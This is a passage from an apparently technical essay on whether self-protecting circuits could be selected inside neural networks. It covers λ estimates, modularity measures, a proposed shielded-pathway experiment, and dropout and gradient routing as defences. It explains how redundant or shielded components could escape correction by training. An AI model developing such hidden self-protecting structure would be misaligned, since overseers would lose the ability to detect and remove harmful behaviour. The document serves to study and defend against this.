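On a larger scale, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measured all 144 heads and feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. It compared changes in each component's causal effect with changes in how steeply the loss rose around its weights, which is closely related to λ. After adjustment for other factors, the median correlation was 0.51, but much of this came from a trend shared by the whole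 model. A measure closer to λ, which roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain a component, was more specific to individual components. However, it didn't follow the growth of a component already in the bracket circuit, which a study of selection would most need to track.

The estimates are also hard to check. Hitchcock and Hoogland (*From Global to Local*, 2025) tested sampling methods on networks whose layers only multiply and add, because those are the only deep networks for which the exact values are known. The best method gave useful estimates for networks with up to about 100 million weights, but no theorem guarantees this. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the usual settings let the samples move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the settings were tight enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only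 the sampling assumptions.

Even an exact λ wouldn't distinguish a useful part from a self-protecting one. Both would have tightly constrained weights, the first because the model needs it and the second because disturbing it makes the model fail. The λ values of separate parts also don't sum to the λ of the whole. If the loss is (u + v)², each weight has a λ of ½ when the other is fixed, but the pair also has a λ of ½, because u can rise while v falls without changing the loss. Two parts that could replace each other therefore both look indispensable when measured separately.

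### Deciding what counts as a module

All these measurements depend on where one part ends and another begins. The standard measure of modularity comes from the study of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. It compares the links inside proposed modules with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [Lₘ/L − (Dₘ/2L)²]

For each module m, Lₘ is the total strength of the links inside it, and Dₘ is the strength of the links at each point, summed over its points. L is the total strength of all the links in the network. A search program tries many ways of dividing the network into modules and keeps the one with the highest Q.

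Someone has to convert a neural network's weights into link strengths, because the network isn't a graph of this kind. Suppose input A feeds neurons H and K, input B feeds only K, H feeds output Y, and K feeds output Z. If all five weights are 1 and their sizes serve as link strengths, the best division puts A, H and Y in one group and B, K and Z in the other, with a Q of 0.3.

Suppose the weights into K are multiplied by 10 and the weight out of it is divided by 10. If K passes on positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones, as many artificial neurons do, the network still gives exactly the same output for every input. But the Q of the old division falls to −0.02, and the best division now groups A with B, K and Z. An investigator could report that A had changed modules even though the network behaves as it did before.

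Measuring link strength by how neurons behave avoids that problem but creates others. For example, two groups of neurons that never communicate can still have strongly related activity because they receive the same input. A finding about selection among modules is therefore more convincing if it holds under several definitions.

### An experiment to separate the two claims

The weak and strong claims predict different results when two parts are equally useful but only one can protect itself. For example, two pathways in a network might receive the same input and start at random strengths, but one has a shield, h, that cuts its weight decay from δ to δ(1 − h) without affecting the output. By the earlier growth rule, the ratio of the shielded pathway's strength to the other's grows in proportion to e^(2δht). If δ is 0.01 and h is 0.5, the ratio grows a hundredfold in 460 units of time.

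The researchers would first train each pathway alone, without the shield, to check that both reach the same loss equally fast. They would then train both together from many seeds, and repeat the runs with the shield disabled and nothing else changed. In that control, each pathway should end up stronger about half the time. Across 100 seeds, chance typically moves the count by about 5, so if the shielded pathway ended up stronger in 53 runs, that would be little evidence that the shield helped, but 65 would be good evidence.

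That result would support only the weak claim, because the researchers installed the shield. A test of the strong claim would start both pathways with weak shields that training could change, and would make stronger shields slightly raise the loss. The control would keep this increase in loss but disconnect the shields from weight decay. The program would also have to apply weight decay separately from the loss. If the decay penalty were part of the loss, strengthening a shield would reduce the penalty, and gradient descent would strengthen shields for that reason alone.

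| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A fixed shield makes no difference to which pathway wins | Neither claim, for this kind of protection |
| A pathway with a fixed shield wins more often than in the control | The weak claim |
| Changeable shields weaken, or strengthen equally often in the control | No support for the strong claim |
| Changeable shields strengthen despite their cost, but only when they work | The strong claim |

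Plain gradient descent should weaken the shields, since the gradient reflects how much they raise the loss but not how they benefit the pathway. A negative result would mean more if the same test could detect shields spreading under a different training method. Researchers could therefore add a training run that regularly replaces weak pathways with slightly altered copies of strong ones. Shields should spread in that run if they raise the loss by a small enough amount.

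No published experiment appears to have combined these elements. In the clock problem, researchers changed the circles' starting strengths, but a strong start also helped the network learn the task. Eurisko's rule H59 acquired a way to raise its own score, but it was only one rule, and there was no control to compare it with.

### Dropout

Dropout is the most common training method that disrupts partnerships between parts. At each training step it switches off each unit in a layer with a fixed probability, often between 0.1 and 0.5. After training, all the units stay on. Its inventors compared it with sexual recombination, because each unit has to work with changing partners. The comparison is loose, because recombination can separate two genes permanently, whereas units that dropout separates are back together within a few steps.

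Dropout could disrupt a self-preserving circuit that needs many units at once. If each unit is dropped with probability 0.1, a circuit that needs all of its units is complete in 59% of training steps if it has five units, but in only 0.5% if it has 50. But dropout weakens large, fragile circuits whether they are harmful or useful.

But it may also reward redundancy. With ten separate five-unit copies of a circuit, at least one is complete in 99.99% of steps. If the circuit does something useful in training, extra copies lower the average loss, and gradient descent can build them. The copies would also back up any harmful side effect that training doesn't reveal.

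Redundancy also makes dropout less able to expose harm. Suppose any one of several copies is enough to cause a failure, and dropout switches each copy off as a whole. A copy then gets a gradient only when it is on and all the others are off. With a dropout probability of 0.1, this happens in 9% of steps if there are two copies and 0.009% if there are five.

The better argument for dropout is that gradient descent is unlikely to build those extra copies if the harm raises the training loss. Dropout is therefore most likely to help against harm that already shows up in that loss. Nobody appears to have tested it on circuits that protect themselves, and many large language models train without it.

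### Gradient routing

Load balancing and dropout change the terms of competition but leave gradient descent to decide which part learns what. Gradient routing, which researchers proposed in 2024, lets developers choose which weights learn from which examples. It multiplies each gradient by a mask:

w ← w − η · m(w, x) · ∂L/∂w

The mask m is 1 if example x may change weight w and 0 if it may not. Developers can use the mask to let all labelled examples of a dangerous subject change only one region of the network, then delete that region after training.

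The method can work even if many examples have no label, for the same reason that one pathway can crowd out another. Suppose two equal pathways start at a strength of 0.001 and have to reach a combined strength of 1. Labelled examples train only the first, and the rest train both. If half the examples have labels, the first pathway ends with 97% of the total strength. If only a tenth have labels, it ends with 66%, and deleting it leaves a third of the ability.

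In the first experiments, routing made a network represent low and high handwritten digits in separate halves of its internal code. Researchers also used it to remove chosen knowledge from language models by deleting a region, and to separate behaviours in a reinforcement-learning agent. In late 2025, a variant called selective gradient masking confined knowledge of biology to part of a small language model trained on Wikipedia. After the researchers deleted that part, restoring the model's performance on biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. When some labels were wrong, the variant also balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than leaving articles labelled as biology out of the training data.

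These tests used models far smaller than the leading ones. Routing also requires developers to decide in advance what to isolate and to label enough examples of it, which they can't do for a self-protecting circuit that nobody has predicted. Deleting a region also removes anything useful it learned, so the model may need a short round of further training.

Routing can create a conflict that gradient descent normally prevents. Suppose a weight has a gradient of −1 on the labelled tenth of the examples and +0.5 on the rest. The average gradient is +0.35, so ordinary training reduces the weight. If only the labelled examples can update it, the weight rises and so does the average loss. A developer who uses routing therefore needs to check how each region affects the loss on examples that can't update it.
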